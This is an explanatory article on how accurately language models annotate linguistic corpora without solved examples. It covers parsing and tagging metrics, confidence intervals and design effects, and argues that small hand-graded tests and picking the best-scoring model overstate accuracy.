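# How reliable language models are at linguistic annotation without examples, and how small tests overstate them

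## What linguistic annotation is and how its accuracy is measured

Linguistic annotation means labelling words or passages of a text for grammar, meaning or use, following a written scheme. The text usually belongs to a corpus, a collection of writing or transcribed speech that linguists have gathered for study. *Adding Linguistic Annotation* (Leech, 2004) gives the example of *present*, which can be a noun (a gift), a verb (to give someone a gift) or an adjective. A search for the spelling returns all three. If every instance is labelled with its word class, a computer can retrieve only the nouns.

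Dictionary makers use such labels to tell the verb *separate* from the adjective without reading through thousands of examples. A grammarian studying the English progressive can search for any form of *be* followed by a verb in *-ing*. Speech synthesisers also need word classes, because the noun *sow* (a pig) and the verb *sow* are pronounced differently. *Towards Corpus-Grounded Agentic LLMs for Multilingual Grammatical Analysis* (Klemen, Arčon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that queries annotated corpora in many languages to answer questions about their grammar. The accuracy of its answers depends on the accuracy of the annotation. Some linguists avoid annotation for that reason. Leech mentions John Sinclair, who preferred the bare text to one carrying an annotator's preferences and mistakes.

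The other difficulty is cost. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of variation and change in the English construction with *consider*, treats expert hand-labelling as the best available standard but hard to extend beyond several thousand tokens. (A token is one unit of text to label, usually a word or a punctuation mark.) Software tagged all 100 million words of the British National Corpus, but nobody corrected them all by hand because it was too expensive. This expense makes general-purpose language models appealing. They are programs trained on very large bodies of text that can follow instructions in ordinary language, including for categories that no existing annotation software covers.

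Linguists annotate language at several levels. The most familiar label is the part-of-speech tag, which gives a word's class, such as noun or verb. Syntactic annotation records how the words of a sentence fit together. Semantic annotation distinguishes *cricket* the sport from *cricket* the insect. Other schemes label what a stretch of language does in a conversation or text, such as whether *okay* acknowledges something or asks for feedback, or which earlier phrase *them* refers to. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme that gives the conversational *like* four functions. One is the quotative, which introduces reported speech or thought, as in "the guy was like no no no".

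### One sentence worked through

"She saw the man with the telescope" can mean either that she looked through the telescope or that the man had it. The eCampusOntario textbook chapter *Trees* uses a nearly identical sentence to show that one string of words can have two structures, because "with the telescope" can modify either the seeing or the person seen. Linguists call this choice prepositional-phrase attachment.

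The table shows the sentence labelled under Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme for marking word classes and the relations between words. Annotators have applied UD to more than 100 languages. It has 17 word-class labels, called *Universal POS tags*. A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation. One word, the root, has no head.

| Word | Tag | Head and relation if she used the telescope | Head and relation if the man had it |
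|---|---|---|---|
| She | PRON | saw, nsubj | saw, nsubj |
| saw | VERB | root | root |
| the | DET | man, det | man, det |
| man | NOUN | saw, obj | saw, obj |
| with | ADP | telescope, case | telescope, case |
| the | DET | telescope, det | telescope, det |
| telescope | NOUN | **saw, obl** | **man, nmod** |

Most of the abbreviations are close to school grammar. The label *nsubj* marks a subject, *obj* an object, and *det* an article or similar word. ADP covers prepositions, and *case* links a preposition to the noun it introduces. The two parses differ only in the last row. Universal Dependencies uses *obl* for a noun that works like an adverbial and depends on a verb, adjective or adverb, and *nmod* for a noun that depends on another noun.

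The table needs only one column of tags because the tags are the same in both readings. A finer tag set would not separate the readings either. The Penn Treebank tags, made for English, would also mark *saw* as past tense and *man* as singular, but both are true whoever had the telescope. A program can therefore tag this sentence perfectly without determining who had the telescope, so a high tagging score is poor evidence of skill at parsing.

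To score a parse, researchers need a reference annotation, the human-made labels against which they compare a program's labels. The field often calls it the gold standard. For sentence structure it usually comes from a treebank, a corpus in which every sentence carries a hand-checked structural analysis. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, define the two usual scores:

- UAS (unlabelled attachment score) = words with the right head ÷ words scored
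- LAS (labelled attachment score) = words with the right head and the right relation ÷ words scored

Suppose the treebank's annotation means that the man has the telescope, but a model links *telescope* to *saw* as *obl*. The other six words are right, so UAS and LAS are both 6/7, about 86%. If the model instead correctly links *telescope* to *man* but labels the relation *obl* rather than *nmod*, UAS is 7/7 and LAS is 6/7. LAS can never be higher than UAS because it requires the correct relation as well as the correct link.

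A stricter measure would count only sentences parsed without any errors, and both of these parses would fail it. Jurafsky and Martin consider that measure too pessimistic to guide development, since most sentences contain some error. But attachment scores can overstate how well a model parses. In the first case, the model got the only ambiguous point in the sentence wrong and still scored 86%. It could make the same mistake in a thousand sentences with this structure and still score 86%. Anyone interested in a particular construction therefore needs to look at the scores for that construction.

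An uninformed baseline is a rule that produces an analysis without looking at the words of the sentence. Its score is what a program could get with no knowledge at all. For example, the rule "link every word to the word on its right, and make the last word the root" finds the correct head for *She* and for both instances of *the* in the telescope sentence. That gives a UAS of 3/7, or 43%, on either reading.

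The score also depends on small decisions about what to count. If the sentence ends with a full stop and the scorer counts it, the score for a parse with one wrong attachment rises from 6/7 to 7/8. In *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026) exclude punctuation, require the full relation name including any subtype, and give no credit for words missing from the model's answer. They warn that their scores are directly comparable only with scores calculated by the same rules.

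### Accuracy, macro F1 and Cohen's kappa

When each item gets a single label, the simplest measure is accuracy. *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines it for tagging as the percentage of tags that match the human ones. Accuracy works well when the categories are about equally common, which is rare in language.

Take an invented sample of 100 instances of *like*, of which ten are quotative. A confusion table sets the reference labels against the model's:

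| | Model: quotative | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: quotative** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Reference: other** | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| **Total** | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The model matches the reference on 2 + 88 = 90 instances, so its accuracy is 90%. But the model is close to useless for a linguist who wants to study quotatives, because it found only two of the ten, and half of the instances it labelled quotative were something else.

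Macro F1 shows this. For each category, precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true instances that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Here the quotatives have a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/10, for an F1 of 0.29. The other uses have a precision of 88/96 and a recall of 88/90, for an F1 of 0.95. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.62, so the ten quotatives count as much as the ninety other instances.

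Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Leech gives the formula as

K = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the observed agreement and P(E) the agreement that chance would produce. The reference has "other" 90% of the time and the model 96% of the time, so two annotators labelling at random at those rates would agree on "other" in 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.864 of cases and on "quotative" in 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004. P(E) is therefore 0.868, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.868) ÷ (1 − 0.868), or 0.24. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level.

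A rule that labels every instance "other" is also 90% accurate, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the model from the rule. The rule's macro F1 is 0.47 and its kappa is exactly 0.

Macro F1 also has a weakness, because its scores for rare categories are based on few instances. If the model had found one more quotative, its macro F1 would have risen from 0.62 to 0.68. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples.

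### Instructions, examples and training

A supervised tagger or parser is a program trained for one annotation task. It learns the conventions of its scheme from many annotated examples and applies them reproducibly and with little computation, but it needs those examples. A tagger trained on modern newspapers may do badly on eighteenth-century letters because their spelling and grammar differ, and a linguist with a new category may have no training data.

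Zero-shot prompting means giving a model instructions for a task but no solved examples. In a zero-shot parsing prompt, Afridi and colleagues tell the model that it is a UD parser for English, list the permitted tags and relations, and ask for every word's tag, head and relation in a fixed machine-readable format, with exactly one root. The sentence follows as a numbered list of words. Few-shot prompting adds solved examples to the prompt, without retraining the model. In the same experiments, the few-shot prompts contain three sentences with their correct parses.

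A supervised parser can learn from all 12,544 training sentences in the English treebank used in those experiments, while a few-shot prompt shows three and a zero-shot prompt shows none. "Zero" describes only the prompt, though. The treebank is public, and Afridi and colleagues cannot rule out that the models' original training data included it or the UD guidelines.

Instructions and examples are also not always clearly separate, because good annotation guidelines contain many illustrations. The prompts of Tichý and colleagues range from two sentences asking whether a film review is positive or negative to a complete tag set for historical letters with many examples. Prompts of the second kind are not strictly zero-shot.

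A zero-shot score therefore measures how a model performs with a particular prompt. If a researcher rewrites the definition of a category, the model has different information, and its labels may change. Tichý and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that even formatting changes that preserve the meaning can affect performance. A claim that a model "is 90% accurate at tagging" is incomplete without the prompt.

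The prompt also determines how much of the annotation the model has to do. Afridi and colleagues supply sentences already divided into words. Tichý and colleagues mark the target word in advance, so their scores do not measure whether the model can find the relevant instances in raw text. When they ask whether an Old English noun is singular or plural, they also supply its grammatical case, which narrows the possibilities. These are reasonable ways to isolate a task, but a linguist starting from plain text has additional work that the scores do not cover.

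### What a score is agreement with

A reference annotation follows a convention, and a different convention would give different right answers. UD makes the preposition depend on its noun. According to the Universal Dependencies guidelines, the older Stanford scheme placed the preposition between its noun and the word that noun modifies, so *with* would depend on *man*, and *telescope* on *with*. A model that produced this older structure would have the wrong UD head for two words and a UAS of 5/7, about 71%. It would score lower than the model that misread the sentence, even though its structure correctly shows that the man had the telescope.

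Word classes raise the same problem. Leech asks whether *New York* is one proper noun or two, and whether *Pope* in *the Pope* is a proper noun at all. Whoever writes the annotation manual has to decide such cases, sometimes arbitrarily, and a label then counts as correct if the manual allows it. The number of categories is also a matter of convention. Tichý and colleagues use historical letters annotated with 139 distinct labels, while UD has 17 tags, so equal accuracy on the two would not mean equal skill.

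Agreement with an annotation scheme also doesn't show that the scheme is good. Leech imagines dividing the dictionary alphabetically into a hundred parts and giving each part its own tag. A computer could apply those tags with 100% accuracy, but they would be worthless for linguistics. Tichý and colleagues make the general point that a score measures conformity to a working definition and does not establish that the analysis behind it is valid. Human annotators can also disagree for defensible reasons, and reference labels contain some errors, so a mismatch does not always mean that the model was wrong.

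A linguist deciding whether to use a language model for this work needs to know how accurate its labels are when the prompt contains instructions but no solved examples. The linguist also needs to know whether decomposition helps, which means splitting an annotation task into subtasks done in separate steps or prompts, such as tagging the words before parsing the sentence. It also matters how much a small test, perhaps on a few dozen sentences, can show about either question.

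## Small tests graded by hand, and what their size can show

The quickest way to find out whether a language model can annotate is to give it a few dozen sentences and read the answers. This costs almost nothing, and a linguist reading the output will notice things that an automatic score misses. Such tests have also led to very strong claims. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (Coppola, 2026) concludes that with well-designed instructions language models are "effectively flawless at POS tagging". That claim is based on a test of 25 sentences, in which the model disagreed with the reference on about one word in ten.

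Coppola is building a system that translates English sentences into logical formulas using a grammar of 16 fixed rules. The grammar got all 33 of its own test sentences right, but only because its dictionary had already settled what each word meant. Coppola proposes that a language model should resolve the ambiguities of ordinary text before the grammar runs. That works only if models are very reliable at tagging words and at deciding where prepositional phrases attach. The experiments on both tasks date from March and April 2025 and used OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without solved examples. Those models are now several generations old and newer ones may do much better, but the statistical limits of a 25-sentence test are the same for any model.

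### About 45 disagreements

The sentences came from the Universal Dependencies corpus and contained 436 tokens. When the model produced full parses, its tags matched the reference for 89.6% of the tokens, leaving about 45 disagreements, or nearly two per sentence. When the prompt asked only for tags, they matched for 91.1% of 202 tokens. Coppola credits the 89.6% to GPT-4o-mini in one table and to the larger GPT-4o in another, so it isn't clear which model produced it.

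Coppola thinks these numbers understate what the models can do. In many of the disagreements, Coppola found that the model's tag was arguably correct and the reference merely followed a convention. This is plausible because some tags, such as those for *New York*, depend on the annotation manual, and better instructions could state its conventions. Coppola also cites other published work on models' linguistic abilities and says that further experiments, omitted for lack of space, support the same conclusion.

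But the conclusion holds only if "many" means nearly all of the disagreements. Even on a generous reading of "effectively flawless" as 99% accuracy, only four errors are allowed in 436 tokens, so at least 41 of the roughly 45 disagreements would have to be excusable. Coppola doesn't say how many were. If 15 were excusable, which most people would call "many", accuracy would rise only to about 93%.

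The Stanford parser, a conventional supervised program, matched 97.8% of the reference tags in Coppola's comparison, so a program can learn the tagging scheme's conventions. Even if the language model's tags described English better than the reference tags did, a linguist who needed labels that follow the scheme would still have had to correct the model's output. The condition about well-designed instructions also has little support, since the best tagging score Coppola reports is 91.1%.

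The score also depends partly on which tokens happened to be sampled. With 391 of 436 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 92%. Even this range assumes that the tokens are independent tests, which they are not.

### Words in one sentence succeed and fail together

A model that tags *flies* as the verb in *fruit flies like a banana* will probably also tag *like* as a preposition, so one misunderstanding produces two wrong tags. Errors also cluster when a sentence is badly punctuated or full of unusual names. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper about error bars for small evaluations, describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. Some passages are easier than others, so answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. Another question about a passage already in the test therefore adds less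 information than a question about a new one.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with a quantity called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tokens per sentence, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two tokens in the same sentence. Dividing the number of tokens by the design effect gives the number of independent tokens that would carry the same information.

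Coppola's sentences average 436 ÷ 25 = 17.4 tokens. The value of ρ is unknown, but even a weak correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 16.4 × 0.05 = 1.82. The 436 tokens are then equivalent to about 240 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 85% to 93%. The effective sample size could range from 436, if ρ were 0, down to 25, if ρ were 1 and every sentence was either entirely right or entirely wrong.

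The true loss of precision could be larger than that. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, cites earlier work in which standard errors more than tripled once the calculation allowed for repeated answers to the same question. A threefold increase corresponds to a design effect of nine, which would mean Coppola's 436 tokens give only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Repeated answers to one question are probably more alike than the words of one sentence, so this figure is closer to a worst case than a best guess.

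Bowyer and colleagues tried several ways of calculating intervals for grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly was reliable at every sample size. The design effect is rougher, but anyone can apply it to a published score in a minute.

### Nineteen sentences out of twenty

Coppola's other test covers prepositional-phrase attachment, such as whether "with the telescope" modifies "saw" or "the man" in "She saw the man with the telescope". GPT-4 resolved 19 of 20 ambiguous sentences correctly, and the Stanford parser resolved 10. Coppola says the test was small because each answer had to be checked by hand. Coppola calls GPT-4's accuracy "near-perfect", but also reports a 95% confidence interval of 76.4% to 99.1%.

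It is worth seeing where that interval comes from. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on 20 sentences varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ 20). In about 95% of tests the score falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician who proposed it in 1927, contains every value of p for which the observed score lies within that distance. For a score of 0.95, the two ends of the interval are the solutions of

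(0.95 − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ 20

This rearranges to 1.192p² − 2.092p + 0.9025 = 0, which has solutions 0.764 and 0.991. As a check on the lower solution, a model with 76.4% accuracy gets 15.3 sentences right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and 1.96 standard deviations above that average is 19.

Many papers use a simpler formula, the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is calculated from that score. For 19 of 20 this gives 85% to 105%, although a score can't exceed 100%. For 20 of 20 it gives an interval of zero width, as if 20 correct answers proved that the model never makes mistakes.

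Bowyer and colleagues tested this formula on simulated models with known accuracies. They generated many artificial test results for each model and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that with 15 right-or-wrong items, a standard t interval contained the true value only 72% of the time. The figure was 69% for the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, and 96% for the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code.

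A mediocre model would sometimes do this well by chance. A model that is right 80% of the time gets all 20 sentences right with probability 0.8²⁰, and exactly 19 right with probability 20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2. These add up to 0.069, so it would match or beat GPT-4's score in about 7% of such tests. A model that is right 90% of the time would do so in 39% of them. In a corpus with 10,000 ambiguous phrases, the 90% model would get about 1,000 attachments wrong and the 80% model about 2,000.

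Coppola also reports that the difference between the two systems is significant, with p = 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. This is the probability of getting at least 19 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, or 21 ÷ 2²⁰. It is good evidence that GPT-4 was not guessing, but it overstates the evidence for a difference from the parser, because the calculation fixes the parser's accuracy at exactly 50%, which is also an estimate from 20 sentences.

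Since both systems analysed the same sentences, a paired test is the better choice. It uses only the sentences that exactly one system got right. GPT-4 made one error. If the parser also got that sentence wrong, GPT-4 was right on all nine sentences where the systems differed, and p is 2 × (1/2)⁹ = 0.004. If the parser got it right, GPT-4 alone was right on ten sentences and the parser alone on one, and p is 0.012. Either way, GPT-4's advantage on these sentences is hard to attribute to chance. But beating a parser that gets half of them wrong is a much weaker achievement than near-perfect accuracy.

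In another experiment, Coppola pointed out the phrase in the prompt and asked GPT-4 what it attached to. GPT-4 scored 95%, but the experiment used the same 20 sentences, so it doesn't make the sample larger.

### What it takes to show a low error rate

Some tests use only one sentence. In Language Log's *GPT-5 can parse headlines!*, a blog post from September 2025, a linguist asked GPT-5 to draw a parse tree for "They cancelled the ceremony to honor Tom Hanks". The model drew two trees, one in which the ceremony was meant to honour Hanks and one in which the cancellation was. The post calls this "Entirely correct!", but the line under its title reads "At least sometimes…", which is about as much as one test sentence can support. A model that succeeded on only 5% of such sentences would pass a one-sentence test 5% of the time, so a single success rules out only success rates below 5%.

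Longer runs without errors rule out smaller error rates. If a model's error rate is e and the items are independent, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect score. For small error rates, the result is close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The error rate could still be as high as about 15% after 20 correct answers and about 3% after 100.

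Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes 299 independent items with no mistakes, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. With one mistake, it takes 473. If the items are dependent, it takes more, and a design effect of 1.82 raises the 299 to about 544 tokens. Coppola's 25 sentences contain 436 tokens, equivalent to about 240 independent ones under that assumption, so they could not have established 99% accuracy even if the model had matched every tag. A perfect score would still have been consistent with an error rate of about 1.25%.

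Few real tests end in a perfect score, so the table gives the Wilson interval for a model that gets 95% of the items right on tests of different sizes.

| Independent items | Right | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 100 | 95 | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 200 | 190 | 91.0% to 97.3% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 93.5% to 96.2% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many items. A test of 200 items may be plenty for a rough idea of whether a model is useful, but it is too small to separate a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 97% of the time.

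How precisely a test measures performance on a category depends mainly on the number of items in that category, which can be far smaller than the size of the test. In the invented sample of 100 instances of *like*, the model's F1 for the ten quotatives was 0.29. F1 is not a simple average, so neither formula above applies to it. Bowyer and colleagues instead treat the four cells of the confusion table as uncertain and calculate F1 for each plausible set of values. For this sample, their method gives a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.60, so 100 items are barely enough to distinguish a useless annotator of quotatives from a middling one.

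### Sentences that someone chose

These calculations are valid only if the items are a random sample of the text the linguist cares about. Examples that someone thought up or picked out reflect what that person finds interesting, so an interval around the model's score on them does not show how well it would do on ordinary text. Adding more examples of the same kind does not fix this.

The choice of test sentences can affect the score more than the choice of model. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested how well models understood several kinds of difficult sentence. GPT-5 scored 46.8% on garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to misread their structure, and 93.7% on the other difficult structures. The test measured comprehension rather than annotation, but using only garden-path sentences would have given a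 very different result from using only the others.

The parser's score on Coppola's attachment test hints at the same thing. *Tree Transformer's Disambiguation Ability of Prepositional Phrase Attachment and Garden Path Effects* (Zhou, Verberne and Wijnholds, 2024) tested a supervised parser on 1,424 sentences built from attachment cases in the Penn Treebank, such as "They provide various services for their customers". That parser chose the right attachment in 79.4% of them, well above the Stanford parser's 50% on Coppola's test. If the Stanford parser were equally accurate on a random set of 20 sentences, it would get 10 or fewer right only about 3 times in 1,000. The parsers and the material differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that Coppola's 20 sentences were unusually hard for a parser and that the gap of 45 percentage points may not carry over to ordinary text.

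The same study shows how little a score means unless it is compared with the score from always giving the same answer. Zhou and colleagues also prompted Zephyr, a small open model from 2023, which scored 62.5%. In their data, 868 of the 1,424 phrases attach to the noun, so always answering "noun" would score 61%. Zephyr's answer was "noun" in 94% of cases, and its score was hardly better. Current models are far stronger, but this comparison is just as necessary for them. Coppola does not report how many of the 20 sentences had each kind of attachment.

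Blackmore and Stone (2025), in *Can LLMs Disambiguate Grounded Language?*, used a search rule to choose their examples. They used an automatic tagger to search more than 150,000 picture captions for noun phrases followed by two prepositional phrases, such as "A toddler with eggs in a bowl". They then removed tagging errors and labelled the remaining 730 examples by hand. In 532 of them, the attachment of the second phrase made no difference to the meaning. For instance, if people are on a ride at a fair, both the people and the ride are at the fair.

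That left 198 captions. Blackmore and Stone gave Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, no solved examples. For each caption, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two continuations, such as "The toddler is in a bowl" and "The eggs are in a bowl". The more probable one was right about 89% of the time, with an interval of about 84% to 93%. Always choosing the nearer noun would have scored 59%.

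This result is compatible with Coppola's 19 out of 20, since 89% lies well inside Coppola's interval. The captions give a narrower range, and the search rule defines the kind of text it applies to. They also provide context for the hand-picked sentences, because nearly three quarters of the captions with this structure had no ambiguity worth resolving, although a treebank's annotators would still have to choose a head for the second phrase. Captions are short and describe visible scenes, so the proportion may be different in newspapers or conversation.

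### Picking the winner

Small tests become even less reliable when a researcher runs many models and reports the best one. The benchmark by Tichý and colleagues includes 48 models, and its task on the functions of *like* has 115 items. Suppose all 48 models took that task, each had a true accuracy of 93%, and their errors were independent. A typical model would get about 107 items right, and the top model would score higher only by luck.

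A model with 93% accuracy has a 0.036 probability of making three or fewer errors on 115 items. Among 48 such models, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.964⁴⁸, or about 83%. The best score would therefore typically be 112 of 115, about 97%. A reader who saw only that score would expect about 30 errors in the next 1,000 labels, when the model would actually make about 70.

Real models don't fail independently. On *like*, Tichý and colleagues found that models of very different quality made similar kinds of mistake, often because the transcripts were hard to divide into clauses. When models get the same items wrong, their scores rise and fall together, and chance has less effect on which one scores highest. The 97% therefore illustrates the mechanism but is not a correction for published scores.

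The same thing can happen with a single model, because language models usually give somewhat different answers when a researcher repeats the same prompt. Choosing the best of several runs therefore selects for luck, as does choosing the best of several prompts. Tichý and colleagues warn that one summary option in their software, which uses the most accurate run, can overstate expected performance. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the model and prompt on one set of items and measuring their accuracy on a fresh set.

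### Thirty sentences, three graders

*Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023) provides the best case for small expert-graded tests. Coppola cites it in support of using language models for linguistic analysis. The results here come from the substantially revised version published in 2025. That version compares three older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, with a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that reasons step by step before answering.

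They gave each model four tasks with 30 items each. In three of the tasks the model had to analyse sentences, mostly by drawing tree diagrams in the style of a standard theory of syntax. The sentences in the first task were ambiguous, such as "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can be about a plaster cast or an expulsion. Those in the second contained recursion, in which a phrase is embedded in another phrase of the same type. Those in the third involved movement, as in "When do you think she will arrive?", where syntacticians would say that *when* started out after *arrive*. For the fourth task they invented 30 small languages of 40 words each and asked the model to work out a rule governing the sounds of each.

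All the sentences and languages were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Three linguistics graduate students marked each answer right or wrong, and it counted as right if at least two accepted it. The table shows o1's scores on the hardest part of each task, with the Wilson interval for 30 items.

| Task | o1 | 95% interval | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw trees for both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.78 | 0.33 or lower |
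| Draw the tree of a recursive sentence | 0.87 | 0.70 to 0.95 | about 0.36 |
| Show movement in a tree | 0.93 | 0.79 to 0.98 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| State where a sound rule applies | 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.78 | below 0.14 |

These intervals are wide, but some of the differences are large enough to detect with 30 items. On movement, o1's interval starts at 79%, while its nearest rival's ends at about 44%. Beguš and colleagues confirmed the difference with a statistical model that allowed for variation between sentences and between graders. Such a model is needed because their 3,600 individual grades are not independent. Having three people grade the same tree reduces the influence of any one person's judgement but doesn't increase the number of sentences tested.

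The evidence is weaker for ambiguous sentences, on which o1 did significantly better than the average of the other three models (p = 0.007). But after Beguš and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, its advantage over each individual model was not statistically significant (p = 0.053 against GPT-4, 0.069 against Llama and 0.22 against GPT-3.5).

The tasks also included easier yes-or-no questions, on which a high score can mean little. Beguš and colleagues asked whether each sentence was ambiguous, and every test sentence was, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. On a similar question about recursion, the three weaker models scored perfectly, while o1, which was by far the best at drawing the trees, wrongly rejected three of the 30 sentences. Beguš and colleagues sensibly left both questions out of their statistical analysis.

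Drawing a tree is different because guessing hardly ever works. A seven-word sentence, such as the question about when she will arrive, has 132 possible trees with two branches at each fork, even without labels. A handful of correct trees for new sentences is therefore strong evidence of some analytic ability. The same goes for the sound rules. In one invented language, o1 worked out that certain consonants double between vowels, a pattern linguists rarely discuss.

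So the test is well suited to checking the claim that models cannot do such things at all. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human* (2025) presents the work of Beguš and colleagues as a challenge to that view. The small sample is no great weakness here, because 28 clear successes in 30 attempts are more than enough to refute a claim that something never happens.

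These 120 items were not designed to measure how accurately o1 would annotate a corpus. Many of the sentences contain structures that are rare in real text. One has a relative clause nested inside another, "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", and Beguš and colleagues chose such sentences because models would have seen so few of them. The 30 ambiguous sentences cover 13 kinds of ambiguity, including prepositional-phrase attachment, so most kinds appear only two or three times. A linguist interested in one kind would learn almost nothing from the overall score about how well o1 handles it.

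The grading was also more lenient than a treebank score. Beguš and colleagues told the graders to ignore mistakes unrelated to the skill being tested. In the tree for "Eliza wanted her cast out", o1 labelled *out* as an adjective, which is nonstandard, but the answer still counted as correct. That is fair when testing whether the model could identify the ambiguity, but in a corpus the label would be an error.

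Beguš and colleagues did not give the test to any human experts, so their scores cannot support the Quanta Magazine headline's claim that AI models now analyse language as well as a human expert. They write that o1's performance is "still often far from perfect" and suggest that teachers could have students look for its mistakes.

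## Tests on large corpora annotated for sentence structure

A treebank contains far more sentences than anyone would grade by hand. Most treebanks come with a fixed test portion, often around 2,000 sentences, which researchers set aside for comparing parsers. To test a language model, they prompt it to analyse every sentence in that portion, and a program compares its answer for each word with the treebank's annotation. Nobody picks the sentences for being interesting. Researchers can compare the model's score with those of supervised parsers, and of uninformed baselines that ignore the words, on the same sentences.

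In an early test, *ChatGPT is a Potential Zero-Shot Dependency Parser*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on the Penn Treebank. ChatGPT found the right head for 40.2% of words, and both the right head and relation for 28.6%. Supervised parsers found the right head for 96% to 97%. Across 12 languages annotated under Universal Dependencies (UD), ChatGPT found both the right head and relation for an average of 31.8% of words. Lin and colleagues took these numbers as evidence of real parsing ability, but they did not report the baseline score a program would get by following a blind rule.

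### Parses made without reading the sentence

Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing*, worked that out for UD treebanks in English, French, German and Hindi. The best blind rule for English links every word to the word on its right, as in the telescope example. It has a UAS of 34.4% on the English Web Treebank. It does well because English puts articles and adjectives before their nouns, and UD makes prepositions depend on the noun that follows.

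Other blind methods do worse. Linking every word to the word on its left gives 23.3%, and copying the tree of some treebank sentence of the same length gives 31.1%. Random trees score 20.1%, but the many very short sentences in the English test set inflate this figure. Random trees match the reference exactly in 11% of sentences, presumably those of one or two words. In French, where the test sentences are longer, random trees score only 6%.

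Ezquerro and colleagues then tested 19 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. In English, only two beat the best blind rule, both 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The better one, Llama 3.1, had a UAS of 39.7%, about five points above the rule. Two models beat the best rule in German and one did in French. None did in Hindi, where the best model scored 19.4%, compared with 25.3% for linking every word to the word on its left.

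ChatGPT's 40% looks much less like parsing next to these baselines, although it comes from a different treebank. Ezquerro and colleagues concluded that most of the models were not doing "any meaningful parsing at all". That fairly describes the models' answers, but it may understate their ability if the prompt did not elicit it well.

### The same treebank with a different prompt

In October 2026, Afridi and colleagues reported far higher scores on the same treebank. They tested two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, on all 2,077 test sentences. Without solved examples, gpt-oss had a UAS of 75.1% and an LAS of 64.7%, and Qwen had 75.7% and 62.9%. Stanza, a supervised parser, scored 90.7% and 88.0%.

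Better models can't explain much of the jump from 40% to 75%, because Qwen2.5-72B came out in the same year as Llama 3.1 70B and is about the same size. The table compares the tests of these two models.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the sentence | the sentence and a numbered list of its words |
| Instructions | a request for a standard format | a description of the task, the permitted tags and relations, and a demand for exactly one root |
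| Solved examples | one short sentence, to show the format | none |
| Output | a ten-column table, mostly blank | named fields for each word |
| Answers that form a proper tree | 66% | 97% |
| Broken answers | scored before and after automatic repair | not repaired; missing words count as wrong |
| Scores reported | heads only | heads and relations, without punctuation |
| UAS | 39.7%, or about 41% after repair | 75.7% |

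Leaving out punctuation may have helped Qwen, but not by much. Punctuation makes up 3,096 of the 25,094 test tokens, so even if Qwen had attached all of it wrongly, its UAS with punctuation included would still be 66%. The prompt and output format probably account for most of the remaining difference, but neither test ran one model with both prompts to confirm this.

Misnumbering is one likely cause of the errors. A parse gives each word's head as a number, so a model that misnumbers the words will link some to the wrong heads even if its analysis of the sentence is otherwise correct. In a sample answer that Ezquerro and colleagues print, the sixth token of a seven-token sentence has token 8 as its head. A repair program can detect that token 8 doesn't exist, but not that a 5 should have been a 4, which may be why repair raised Llama's score by only 1.5 points. Afridi and colleagues gave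 their models the token numbers, which reduced the amount of counting required.

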